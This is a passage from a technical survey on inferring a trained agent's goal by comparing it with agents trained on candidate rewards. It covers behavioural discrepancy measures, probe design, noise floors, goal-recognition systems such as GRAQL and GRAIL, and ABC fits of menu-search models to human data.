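$$d_{\text{act}}(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

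A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi'(a\mid s)}$, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. Its value depends on the order of the two policies, so Hussing and colleagues average the values for both orders. Calculating it requires both policies' action probabilities. An outsider who can only watch the target would have to estimate the target's probabilities from repeated visits to the same states.

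KL divergence depends heavily on how random the policies are. If two robot controllers draw an action from normal distributions with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $(m_1-m_2)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A gap of 0.2 between the means gives a divergence of 2 when $\sigma = 0.1$ but only 0.02 when $\sigma = 1$. Hussing and colleagues developed a training method that adds randomness where value estimates are uncertain, and it cut the KL divergence between policies trained with different random seeds by a factor of about 100. Because the added randomness could lower the divergence by itself, they also measured the distance between the policies' actions, which fell too.

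KL divergence is infinite if one policy takes an action that the other never takes. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, stays finite but reaches its maximum whenever two distributions do not overlap, however close they are. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recommends the Wasserstein distance for this reason. It is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages this distance over observations to compare agents' policies. An average of zero does not show that the policies match on observations outside the sample.

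*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) uses graded distances between single actions in games. In poker, for example, betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a small difference, and folding counts as a large one. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) approximates each policy with logical rules, then compares what the rules predict in the same state. This makes the differences easier to read but misses any behaviour the rules don't capture.

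All of these measures ignore what the actions lead to. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) partly corrects for this by counting a disagreement only if the two actions lead to different next states. This excludes disagreements over button presses that have no effect, but still counts those over the coin agents' choice of route.

Matching actions by step number instead of by state can also overstate how far two policies differ. In an example from *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), one run of a language-model agent books a hotel and then a flight, and another books the flight first. The runs differ at both of these steps, although they end in the same confirmation.

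Small differences also accumulate in comparisons of whole trajectories. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions. For two deterministic policies, this distance depends only on the probability that an episode never reaches a state where they choose different actions. If they disagree in 1 per cent of states and the steps are treated as independent, a 200-step episode has a probability of about $0.99^{200}$, or 13 per cent, of never reaching such a state. Almost any two networks would therefore look very different in long episodes.

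### States visited

An investigator who has only recordings can compare where the agents go. The occupancy measure of a policy gives the share of time it spends on each state and action, with later steps counting for less:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

Dropping the actions gives a distribution over states. In a small grid, the investigator can compare two such distributions by total variation. The table's 0.83 figures come from this calculation without discounting. In the usual layout, each coin agent acts in six squares, and they share only the starting one.

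Large environments rarely produce exactly the same state twice, so the measure must treat similar states as similar. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, convert each state and action into a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ and compare the averages:

$$d_{\text{occ}}(\pi,\pi') = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi}}[\phi(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^{\pi'}}[\phi(s,a)]\big\rVert.$$

With suitable features, this is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only if the distributions are identical. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis use random cosine functions as features and estimate the averages from sampled trajectories. They designed the measure to discover varied, high-performing policies, not to infer goals. The user must set a width, which determines how close two states must be to count as similar. If the width is too large, the measure hides the difference between a coin and the empty square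 beside it, and if it is too small, every pair of trajectories looks unrelated.

The discount factor also affects the measured difference. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the fiftieth step after the start has a weight of about 0.005 relative to the first, so two agents whose behaviour differs only late in an episode look almost the same. Agents with the same goal look different if one keeps to the left of a corridor and the other to the right.

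*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) compares the states of two independent runs at the same points in time, and defines the distance as the expected largest gap between them. Because only the largest gap counts, one brief detour can determine the distance. If the policy or the environment is random, even two runs of the same policy have a positive distance.

### Path lengths and objects reached

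*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a more selective approach in which the investigator chooses the aspect of behaviour that matters, reduces each trajectory to it, and compares the resulting distributions. For path length $L$, the simplest discrepancy is the difference in means, $|\mathbb{E}_\pi[L]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[L]|$. But an agent that always takes 10 steps has the same mean as one that takes 5 steps half the time and 15 the other half, even though the Wasserstein distance between their path lengths is 5. Both measures ignore direction, so agents heading for equally distant objects on opposite sides of the start look identical. Both may also make a clumsy agent look as if it has a different goal merely because it takes longer.

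Recording which of two objects an agent reaches first is closer to the question of goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran each agent for 100 episodes in mazes containing a given pair of objects. They recorded how often it reached each object first, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. If $p_o$ and $q_o$ are two agents' frequencies for outcome $o$, their total variation distance is

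$$d_{\text{obj}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o |p_o-q_o|.$$

With 100 episodes, a frequency near one half has a standard error of 0.05, so a difference of 0.05 between two agents means little. The measure ignores the route an agent takes, which is usually an advantage. It can mislead if one object is nearer or lies on the way to the other, so the investigator should vary their positions. It also requires a guess about which objects matter. If the target is following the left-hand wall, it may reach one object more often and appear to prefer it.

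### Classifier accuracy

A classifier can search for differences that the investigator did not think of. The investigator trains it on trajectories labelled by agent, then tests it on new trajectories, half from each. *Likelihood-free inference via classification* (2014) proposed this kind of discrepancy for simulators in general. If $P$ and $P'$ are the two trajectory distributions, the best possible accuracy is

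$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P'),$$

where TV is total variation. A follow-up, *Classification and Bayesian Optimization for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2015), illustrates the scale with bell curves. Accuracy is about 60 per cent for curves centred on 0 and 0.5, and falls to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when the centres coincide.

The method needs many trajectories and a classifier good enough to find the differences. Accuracy near 50 per cent may only mean that the classifier is weak. The more likely problem with neural-network agents is accuracy near 100 per cent for every pair, because each agent has some habit that identifies it. The accuracies are then too similar to rank the candidates. Showing the classifier only coarse events, such as the order in which an agent touches objects, would reduce this problem.

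For inferring goals, comparing which object each policy reaches is usually a better main measure than any of the more detailed ones. The classifier is more useful as a check. If it easily separates the target from a comparison agent that supposedly matches it, the investigator should look at what the classifier relies on.

### Whose states to use

Measures of action divergence compare policies over a set of states, and the choice of states can reverse the result. Suppose the coin is in the top-left corner, the target is the upward-first coin agent, and we compare it with the sideways-first coin agent and the corner agent.

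| States taken from | Disagreement with coin comparison agent | Disagreement with corner agent |
|---|---|---|
| the target's path | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| the corner agent's path | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The target matches the coin agent perfectly along the target's own path. Along the corner agent's path, the target looks closer to the corner agent. This is because the path enters squares where the target and the coin agent would not normally be, and when the coin is both above and to the left, they choose different ways back.

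Hussing and colleagues take states from the evaluation runs of the policies they compare, partly to avoid giving weight to states those policies rarely visit. Rahmani and colleagues use only the target's trajectories when scoring attempts to reproduce a hidden game-playing policy. The target's states are also a sensible starting point for inferring goals, since the behaviour to be explained occurs in them. However, a comparison agent may never have learned what to do in those states, so it may act erratically and look distant from the target despite pursuing the same goal.

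If the test states come from each comparison agent in turn, every candidate is tested on different states, so the discrepancies are not directly comparable. A fairer method is to start all agents in the same probe environments, let each follow its own policy, and compare outcomes. If the investigator also wants to compare actions, they can pool states from the target and all the comparison agents, give each agent's states equal weight, and report the results separately by source. A candidate has weak support if its agents match the target best only on states taken from those agents.

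### Choosing probe environments

Probe environments should make the candidate agents act differently in ways that matter. The algorithm in *I Don't Think So* (2021) finds states where two agents do this. It lets one agent act and checks at every step which action the other would choose. When their choices differ, it runs each agent separately from that state for a fixed number of steps. It can then rank the disagreements by the difference in value between the states the agents end up in, using both agents' value estimates. An investigator could run this on a "coin" agent and a "right-hand end" agent, then start the target from the states where the highest-ranked disagreements occurred.

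Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments before observing any behaviour in them. Their method looks for an environment in which no single policy does well under all the plausible rewards. With $P(R)$ for the current probability of each reward, it selects

$$\arg\max_{T}\,\min_{\pi}\sum_R P(R)\big[V^*(T,R)-V(T,R,\pi)\big],$$

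where $V(T,R,\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$ in environment $T$, and $V^*$ is the best possible return. In their example, two rewards have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and $\gamma = 0.9$. In one maze, a single route is optimal for both, so the sum is zero and the maze is uninformative. In another, the best route for the likelier reward earns nothing under the other, whose own best route is worth $0.9^{12}$. The sum is then $0.3 \times 0.9^{12}$, or about 0.085 (the example itself prints 0.06), and the method picks this maze.

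Rewards inferred this way scored 71 in new versions of a continuous maze, compared with 53 when the demonstrations came from randomly chosen environments. For a simulated swimmer, the scores were 69 and 53. Random choice did slightly better for two other simulated robots, but the error margins overlapped. The experts in this framework were approximately optimal in each new environment. A frozen target may not be, so the trained agents could still behave the same on a probe where optimal policies differ.

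It is therefore safer to choose probes by how the trained comparison agents behave. Let $P_i$ be the distribution of outcomes in one episode, averaged over the agents trained on candidate $R_i$, and let $p_i$ be that candidate's probability. The expected information from the episode is

$$I = H\Big(\sum_i p_i P_i\Big) - \sum_i p_i H(P_i),$$

where $H$ is entropy. With two equally likely candidates, a probe in which one group takes the coin 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent gives 0.53 bits. Rates of 60 and 40 per cent give only 0.03 bits. Trying many probes and keeping the best will favour some that look good by chance, so the investigator should keep a few comparison agents aside and check the chosen probes on them.

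Active probing did not help much in Rahmani and colleagues' experiments, in which language models tried to reconstruct hidden game-playing programs. The models either only watched the programs play or also designed opponents to test them. Designing opponents improved the result in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but the average error fell by only 0.052 for the model that benefited most and 0.013 for the next. The models already watched 20 matches against varied opponents in each round, which may have shown them most of what they needed. Watching would be much less useful in CoinRun if every level had the coin at the right-hand end.

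### The same-reward noise floor

A discrepancy of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two agents trained on the same reward tend to be. The investigator can measure this noise floor by training $K$ agents on one candidate with different seeds and averaging over all pairs:

$$F(R) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k} d(\pi_{R,j},\pi_{R,k}).$$

Hussing and colleagues trained policies with ten seeds on each of 18 simulated control tasks, ran each policy 20 times, and computed the symmetric KL divergence for every pair. Standard algorithms achieved high returns overall, but their policies differed greatly between seeds. In one task, a simulated cheetah learned to start with a small hop in one training run, with a walk in another, and with a medium hop followed by a larger jump in a third. These agents would score as very different on a discrepancy measure based on joint movements,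 although all three had learned to run for the same reward.

The invented CoinRun rates from the previous section show how to use the floor. For the "right-hand end" agents, the floor (the average gap between pairs of agents) is 0.10. The target is 0.07 away from them on average, so it is no further from these agents than they are from each other. For the "coin" agents, the floor is 0.23, mostly because of the unusual fifth seed, and the target is 0.60 away.

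A formal test is to pool the target with the $K$ comparison agents and compute each policy's average distance from the others. If the target came from the same training process, every policy is equally likely to have the largest average distance, so the target will have it with probability $1/(K+1)$ (ignoring ties). The target has the largest average distance of the six policies in the "coin" pool, but this would happen by chance one time in six. Reducing that probability to 5 per cent requires 19 comparison agents.

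Some of the floor comes from the limited number of episodes. The target's rate of 0.20 was measured on only 20 levels, so its standard error is about 0.09. The investigator can estimate this part of the floor by comparing two separate batches of episodes from the same agent. Running more episodes will reduce it, but won't reduce the differences between seeds.

The investigator can also use the floor to choose the tolerance in ABC, for example by setting $\epsilon$ so that 90 per cent of same-reward pairs fall within it. They need to measure the floor again for each discrepancy and set of probes, and should prefer a discrepancy whose gaps between candidates are large compared with its floor.

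### Lack of skill and a different goal

A target that fails to reach the coin may not want it or may not be able to get it. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to separate these cases using the agents' $Q$-values, their estimates of the return from each action. When two agents choose different actions, the method runs each of them separately for $k$ steps. It treats the disagreement as a difference in preference if three conditions hold:

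1. Both agents strongly favour their chosen action. The measure is the largest value after applying a softmax to each agent's $Q$-values, averaged over the two agents, and a suitable threshold is 0.8 or more.
2. They value the original state similarly, within about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. They value the states they end up in similarly, again within about 0.1.

If one agent ends up much less satisfied than the other, the likelier explanation is a lack of skill. The conditions are strict and can reject real differences in preference. A square next to the coin is worth a lot to a coin agent and perhaps little to a corner agent, so their disagreement about it fails the second condition. The method also needs both agents' $Q$-values, which some trained policies do not have and outsiders usually cannot see. The $Q$-value estimates may also be wrong in an unfamiliar probe environment.

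A behavioural alternative is to record failures separately, as Brown and Young do with episodes in which the agent reaches neither object. Suppose a target reaches the coin in 8 of 100 episodes, the right-hand end in 32, and neither in 60, while a comparison agent's figures are 18, 72 and 10. The total variation distance is large, at 0.5, but both agents go to the right-hand end in 80 per cent of the episodes in which they reach either place. The simplest explanation is that the target has the same preference and less skill. This is not certain, because the target may fail mostly in levels where it was heading for the coin.

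A control experiment can test that possibility. The investigator puts the coin behind an obstacle in one set of levels and the right-hand end behind the same kind of obstacle in another. If the target gets past the obstacle to reach the right-hand end but not to reach the coin, lack of skill is a poor explanation for its failure to reach the coin. The experiment also checks the capability condition in Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation. If the target cannot pass the obstacle in either set, those levels provide little evidence about its goal.

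In a small gridworld, Langosco and colleagues tested their formal criterion for whether an agent or a fixed rule better explains a policy's behaviour. One policy walked to the wrong place when they moved its goal, and another got stuck when they moved its starting position. The criterion classified the first as an agent and the second as a non-agent. This simple test had one clear example of each failure, and a policy that pursues a goal but sometimes gets stuck would be harder to classify.

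### Distances between reward functions

Measures such as EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) compare two written reward functions without training a policy on either. EPIC removes differences due to shaping, as Skalse and Abate's distance does, then measures how closely the remaining rewards correlate. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC and proved that a low distance limits the return lost by optimising one reward in place of the other. EPIC cannot compare a target policy with a candidate reward, because the target's reward is unknown. It also doesn't predict how similarly the trained agents will behave. The "coin" and "right-hand end" rewards differ but can produce identical agents, and agents can train differently on a reward and its shaped version even though the distance between them is zero. Before training, EPIC can help the investigator identify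 which rewards are shaped versions of the same candidate.

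## Experiments with a known reward, and fits to people

Researchers can test in two ways whether training new agents can reveal an observed agent's goal. In a recovery experiment, they choose a reward, simulate an agent that pursues it, and check whether their method infers that reward from the agent's behaviour. In a fit to people, they infer parameters from human behaviour and check how well a simulated agent with those parameters predicts what people do. Nobody knows a person's true parameters, so researchers can judge such a fit only by its predictions.

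### Recovering rewards from path lengths

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski tested their algorithm on a gridworld in which the agent starts at a random square on the edge and walks to the centre, where it gets a large reward and the episode ends. The observer learns only where the agent started and how many steps it took. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski compare this to inferring someone's taste in scenery from the length of their commute.

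Each square may have any of two or three features, which one can picture as swamp, forest and mountains. The reward for entering square $s$ is

$$R(s) = \theta^{\top}\phi(s) - 0.05,$$

where $\phi(s)$ records which features the square has, $\theta$ gives a penalty between −1 and 0 for each feature, and 0.05 is the cost of a step. The task is to infer $\theta$. For each value it considers, the algorithm trains an agent by Q-learning and scores that agent against the observations in one of three ways:

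- The **exact method** adds up the probabilities of all paths with the right start and length. With four actions, there are about 17 million action sequences of 12 steps, so Kangasrääsiö and Kaski left out longer walks when they tested this method.
- The **Monte Carlo method** simulates many walks and counts how many have the observed start and length.
- **ABC** measures how far the simulated path lengths are from the observed ones, on average, for each starting square. The discrepancy is the logarithm of that average.

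On grids of 9 by 9 and 11 by 11 squares, ABC and Monte Carlo recovered the penalties about as accurately as the exact method. Over 30 repetitions, the differences between the three were not statistically significant, and all three beat random guesses. The two approximate methods also worked on larger grids, where the exact calculation would have taken too long.

Random guesses were easy to beat in this experiment. To make the penalties easier to identify, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used the same true values throughout, −0.33 and −0.67 for two features and −0.25, −0.5 and −0.75 for three. These are spread evenly around −0.5, the middle of the allowed range. Always answering −0.5, regardless of the data, would have been a more demanding baseline. With two features, its typical error would be 0.17 per penalty, half the 0.34 expected from a random draw.

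The likelihood plots are better evidence that path lengths carry information about the reward. In a representative example with two features, the data identified the ratio of the two penalties well but left their overall scale uncertain. The step cost probably explains this. At a penalty of 0.33, avoiding one bad square is worth a detour of about six steps, and at 0.66 it is worth about thirteen. Few detours on a small grid are that long, so agents with either penalty would choose much the same routes. An investigator comparing candidate rewards may therefore find it easy to tell "dislikes swamp twice as much as forest" from the reverse, but hard to tell "dislikes both" from "dislikes both intensely".

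The grid's layout also affected how precisely the penalties could be inferred. Some grids gave a narrow likelihood for both penalties, and others gave a wide one for both. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski generated the features by placing walls at random, so how much they could learn about a given reward depended partly on luck.

The experiment has no simulator error because the observed agent and the comparison agents walk the same grid, learn by the same algorithm, and have rewards of the same form. The results therefore show that ABC can work with very limited data when the simulator is accurate.

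### One trained agent per goal

Goal recognition means working out which of several goals an agent is pursuing, usually before the agent reaches it. Traditional methods need a hand-written model of the environment and a planner, a program that searches the model for a good sequence of actions. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, replaced both with training. Their system, GRAQL, trains one Q-learning agent for each candidate goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. It then picks the goal whose agent best matches the observed behaviour.

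GRAQL turns each agent's Q-values into a policy by dividing each action's value by the total,

$$\pi_g(a\mid s)=\frac{Q_g(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}Q_g(s,a')},$$

and offers three ways to compare an agent with the observed states and actions:

- **MaxUtil** adds up the Q-values of the observed actions, $\sum_i Q_g(s_i,a_i)$. The goal with the highest total wins.
- **KL divergence** compares $\pi_g$ with a made-up policy that always takes the observed actions in the observed states.
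- **Divergence Point** finds the first observed action to which $\pi_g$ gives a probability of 0.1 or less. The later this happens, the better the match.

Amado and colleagues used three domains: Blocks (stacking blocks), Hanoi (the Towers of Hanoi puzzle) and SkGrid (moving around a grid). They wrote ten problems for each, with four candidate goals deliberately placed close together. They hid some of the observations, and in some tests they added noise by forcing the observed agent to take two bad steps and then recover. The table gives GRAQL's accuracy next to that of an older recogniser that uses a planner.

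| Observations | Domain | MaxUtil | KL divergence | Divergence Point | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Blocks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| All | Hanoi | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| All | SkGrid | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 10 per cent | Blocks | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 10 per cent | Hanoi | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10 per cent | SkGrid | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Half, with noise | Blocks | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
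| Half, with noise | Hanoi | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Half, with noise | SkGrid | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

These figures look better than they are because accuracy here counts a separate yes-or-no answer for each of the four goals. A recogniser that names one wrong goal still gets two of the four answers right, so random guessing scores about 0.63. On SkGrid, with 10 per cent of the observations, the recogniser using KL divergence scored 0.90, which means it named the right goal in eight of the ten problems. With only ten problems per row, one more mistake lowers the score by 0.05.

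KL divergence was perfect with full observations, but it did no better than guessing on noisy, half-hidden Blocks trajectories. MaxUtil did much better on those trajectories, probably because a few bad steps change a sum of values only slightly. But Q-values rise as an agent gets closer to a goal, so an agent that walks past one candidate goal on its way to another builds up a high MaxUtil score for both. In CoinRun, an agent running past the coin to the right-hand end would look like a coin-seeker for much of the level.

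Divergence Point did worst on SkGrid, and the formula for $\pi_g$ suggests why. Amado and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9. On an open grid with four moves, a step away from the goal leaves the agent two squares further from it than a step towards it would, so the step away has $0.9^2 = 0.81$ times the value. If two moves lead towards the goal and two lead away, $\pi_g$ for a fully trained agent gives each move towards the goal a probability of 28 per cent and each move away 22 per cent. No move falls below the 10 per cent threshold, so the measure cannot rule out any goal. Amado and colleagues found that Divergence Point often returned several goals because it could not separate them.

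The same arithmetic shows how unrealistic the observation model is, since $\pi_g$ describes an agent that wanders almost at random, while the observed agents took shortest routes. GRAQL can still work because it only has to rank the candidates, and a slight preference in the right direction is enough for that. A posterior probability computed from the same policies would be much less trustworthy than the ranking.

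Amado and colleagues also found that the agents did not need much training. After 500, 10,000 or 30,000 episodes, the lengths of the agents' plans differed by only around 5 per cent, sometimes in favour of the shorter training. Often the most important factor was whether the agent had reached its goal at least once. They therefore used 500 episodes throughout, even though many of the resulting agents were poor at reaching their goals. This is encouraging for anyone who has to train many comparison agents, but these agents worked in small environments and used a table of values for every state and action. A neural network learns very little from reaching a coin once, so it would probably need more training.

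Leaving out part of the record lowered accuracy more in some domains than in others. MaxUtil still did well on Blocks and Hanoi when it had only the actions, without the states, but its accuracy on SkGrid fell to 0.54. On a grid, "up" is a good move from about half of all squares, so a list of moves without positions is weak evidence of the destination.

A planner produced the observed behaviour and Q-learning trained the comparison agents, whereas Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's gridworld used the same algorithm for both. The mismatch was mild, since the planner and the Q-learning agents both searched for efficient routes to the same goals.

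### Later goal recognisers

GRAQL stores values in tables, so it cannot handle continuous states and actions unless one first divides them into cells. Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025), in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, instead trained a neural-network policy for each goal. They tested their system, DRACO, on grid navigation and a simulated robot arm, and reported better recognition than GRAQL, especially on the arm. They point out that the policies need not be optimal, as long as the policy for each goal resembles the observed agent's behaviour when pursuing that goal more than its behaviour when pursuing any other.

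DRACO compares observed actions with a policy using the average distance between the observed action and an action sampled from the policy, and using the Z-score, $|a-\mu|/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the policy's action in that state. When comparing goals, the Z-score favours vague policies, because a large $\sigma$ lowers the score of every action. Suppose the observed action is 0.2 from the mean of a precise policy with $\sigma=0.1$, and 0.5 from the mean of a vague policy with $\sigma=1$. The Z-scores are 2 and 0.5, so the vague policy appears to fit better. But the observed action is about 1.5 times as likely under the precise policy, since a normal distribution's density is also divided by $\sigma$. The Z-score could therefore favour a goal only because its agent trained badly and its policy stayed vague, which comparing likelihoods would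 avoid.

Several successors are designed to avoid training a new agent for each added goal. *ODGR* (2024) reuses the Q-values of goals already learned, and *General Dynamic Goal Recognition* (Elhadad and Mirsky, 2025) trains a single agent that takes the goal as an input. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) trains a network to judge whether two trajectories lead to the same goal, in effect learning the discrepancy measure from data. A new goal then needs as little as one example trajectory.

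GRAML's training data never include two separately trained agents with the same goal, which is a gap if the system is used to compare trained policies. One version of the system has a separate agent for each training goal, and the other has a single agent for all of them, so two trajectories with the same goal always come from the same policy. The network therefore cannot learn which differences between seeds to ignore. Training several agents per goal would fix this. Shamir and Mirsky's tests do include another useful kind of variation, since in the continuous environments the example trajectories came from a different algorithm than the trajectories to be recognised.

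Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, studied the case where the observed agent has habits that the comparison agents lack. Their example is a person who walks to the shop through a park to the north, although going east first would be just as quick. If this person sets off east, they are probably going to work. A recogniser based only on shortest routes cannot infer this, because a shortest route to either place can start east.

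One experiment tested GRAQL in a nine-by-nine grid with two goals, one in the north-east and one in the south-east. The observed agent always went north first to reach one and east first to reach the other, but Q-learning had mostly explored routes that started east for both. With the first 20 to 40 per cent of each path visible, GRAQL's F1 score was between 0.3 and 0.5, no better than guessing between the two goals, even though the agent's paths were all optimal. The F1 score combines the share of named goals that are right with the share of true goals that are named.

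GRAIL scored a perfect 1.0 on the same paths. It trains a policy for each goal by imitating recorded examples of the agent pursuing that goal, so the policies pick up the agent's habits. When the agent made pointless turns before each move, GRAIL still did better than GRAQL, but by less. With six goals and 30 per cent of the path visible, its three versions scored between 0.77 and 0.84, against 0.57 for GRAQL. With clean shortest paths the advantage largely disappeared, with GRAQL scoring 0.87 and the three versions of GRAIL between 0.79 and 0.92.

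The comparison isn't entirely even, because GRAIL had earlier recordings of the same agent pursuing each goal. An investigator with a single target policy has no such recordings. The closest substitute is a set of comparison agents trained with the target's pipeline. These agents may share the target's habits if the habits come from the pipeline. If a habit such as going north first comes from the random seed, training more agents will only show how common that habit is.

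### A model of people searching menus

People have no training pipeline that researchers can copy. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues used an existing model in which a simulated user learns to search a computer menu for a target item. The menu has eight items in two groups of related words. At each step, the user can look at any item, select the item they are looking at, or declare that the target is not there. Looking at an item reveals how closely its meaning is related to the target. Each step carries a penalty equal to the time it takes, and the user receives a large reward for a correct answer or a large penalty for a wrong one. The simulated user learns its search strategy by Q-learning over 20 million practice episodes.

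The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 21 people had to click a named item as quickly as possible. About 10 per cent of the menus did not contain it. The experimenters had recorded eye movements as well as click times, but Kangasrääsiö and colleagues gave ABC only the times. They used up to four parameters:

- the duration of a fixation, which is a pause of the eyes on one item
- the extra time needed to select an item
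- the probability of recalling the whole menu after the first look
- the probability of noticing, out of the corner of the eye, how relevant the neighbouring items are

The first of the paper's three studies inferred only the fixation duration. The model originally used 400 milliseconds, a value from the literature, while ABC estimated 244. This lowered the predicted average time per menu from 1.49 seconds to 0.93, close to the 0.92 seconds people took. However, when Kangasrääsiö and colleagues looked separately at menus without the target, the predictions were around four to six times too long. So few menus lacked the target that errors on them hardly affected the average.

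Study 2 required the model to match the times for both kinds of menu, and added the other parameters one at a time.

| Model | Time, target absent (ms) | Time, target present (ms) | Fixations, absent | Fixations, present | Inferred fixation duration (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,500 | 770 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 210 |
| + selection delay | 1,300 | 1,000 | about 6 | about 3 | 170 |
| + menu recall | 570 | 980 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 290 |
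| + view of neighbouring items | 640 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 280 |
| People | 490 | 970 | 1.9 | 2.2 | |

Recall made the biggest difference. Without it, the simulated user had to check most of the menu before giving up, whereas people often needed only a glance or two. Letting the simulated user see neighbouring items moved its average times slightly further from people's but brought the spread of times closer.

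The inferred values changed with the model, even though the human data stayed the same. The estimated fixation duration rose from 170 to 290 milliseconds when the model gained the ability to recall menus. The estimated probability of recall then fell from 87 to 69 per cent when the simulated user could also see neighbouring items. An estimate from this kind of fit therefore depends on the rest of the model, and a narrow posterior does not include uncertainty about those other parts.

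The last two models also predicted the number of fixations well, even though ABC had not used it. This check was not completely independent, because Kangasrääsiö and colleagues added these abilities partly after noticing that the original model looked at too many items. The eye-movement data therefore influenced which parameters the model had, though not their values.

Study 3 fitted the model to five individuals, inferring only the two probabilities. The estimates for recall ranged from 54 to 76 per cent. For most of the five, the model fitted to that person predicted at least three of four measures better than the model fitted to everyone. Two of the four measures were the person's own times, which ABC had used in the fit, so only the improvements in predicting the number of fixations count as predictions of new data.

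Even an individual model fitted one user, S8, badly. S8 looked at 3.1 items on average before deciding that the target was missing, and Kangasrääsiö and colleagues suspected that S8 was unusually careful. The model fixed the reward for a correct answer in advance, so it could not represent someone who cares more than others about avoiding mistakes. S8's fitted recall probability was the lowest of the five users, which may reflect caution rather than poor memory.

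This limits what we can learn from the menu studies about inferring goals. The fixation duration and the selection delay do affect the reward, which penalizes time. But every version assumed that the simulated user aimed to be quick and correct, with a fixed trade-off between the two, so the studies mostly inferred abilities.

### Matching times with the wrong eye movements

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski later fitted a similar model to the same experiment and obtained a full posterior for three parameters. The ABC fit again used only the times, comparing simulated and observed averages and standard deviations for each of the two kinds of menu. The most probable values were a fixation duration of 260 milliseconds, a selection delay of 50 milliseconds and a recall probability of 80 per cent.

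| | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time, target absent (ms) | 430 | 470 |
| Time, target present (ms) | 980 | 970 |
| Eye movements, target absent | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Eye movements, target present | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The times match well, but the fit adjusted three parameters to match just those four numbers. The eye movements are a fairer test, and the model matches them less closely. It predicts too few when the target is absent and too many when it is present.

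The model's times can still be right because it looked more often than people did, but more briefly. When the target was present, its 3.1 fixations of 260 milliseconds took about 810 milliseconds, and moving the eyes and selecting the item account for the rest of its time. The people in the first paper looked at only 2.2 items, but for 420 milliseconds each, which comes to about 920.

The selection delay is probably part of the explanation. The first paper estimated it at around 300 milliseconds, six times the later estimate. Human fixations in menus with the target were long partly because people kept looking at the item while they confirmed and clicked it. A model with almost no selection delay has to account for that time in another way, such as extra looks. The two papers predict almost the same click times with very different delays, so we can't tell from click times alone how people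 spend that time. Other differences between the two models may also have contributed.

The posterior contained some signs of this. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski found that the fixation duration was correlated with both of the other parameters, because a longer fixation and a longer delay both slow the user down, and better recall makes up for it. The estimate of the delay was also rather uncertain. But only data outside the fit revealed that even the posterior's most probable point gave the wrong pattern of eye movements.

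If a check of this kind fails, the fault could lie in the reward, the simulated eyes, the memory, or the learning algorithm. When Kangasrääsiö and colleagues reran the original model, even its search order changed from one training run to the next, probably because several strategies were almost equally good. A mismatch in eye movements might therefore come partly from an unlucky run, so it is not evidence that people have a goal other than speed and accuracy.

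Passing the check would not prove the goal right either. Suppose people were trying to save effort, and each eye movement took a fixed amount of it. In this model, each eye movement also takes a roughly fixed amount of time, so users minimising effort would search much like users minimising time. Both rewards could predict the click times and the number of looks. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need a menu in which the quickest search takes more eye movements than a slower one.

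### Using both kinds of test on a trained policy

An investigator studying a trained policy can borrow from both designs. The menu studies suggest leaving some behaviour out of the inference and using it to check the result. In CoinRun, for example, one could compute the posterior from where the target policy ends up, then check whether agents trained on the most probable candidate reward hesitate, turn back or avoid enemies in the same places as the target. Large differences would be a reason to look for a missing candidate or a fault in the comparison agents' training.

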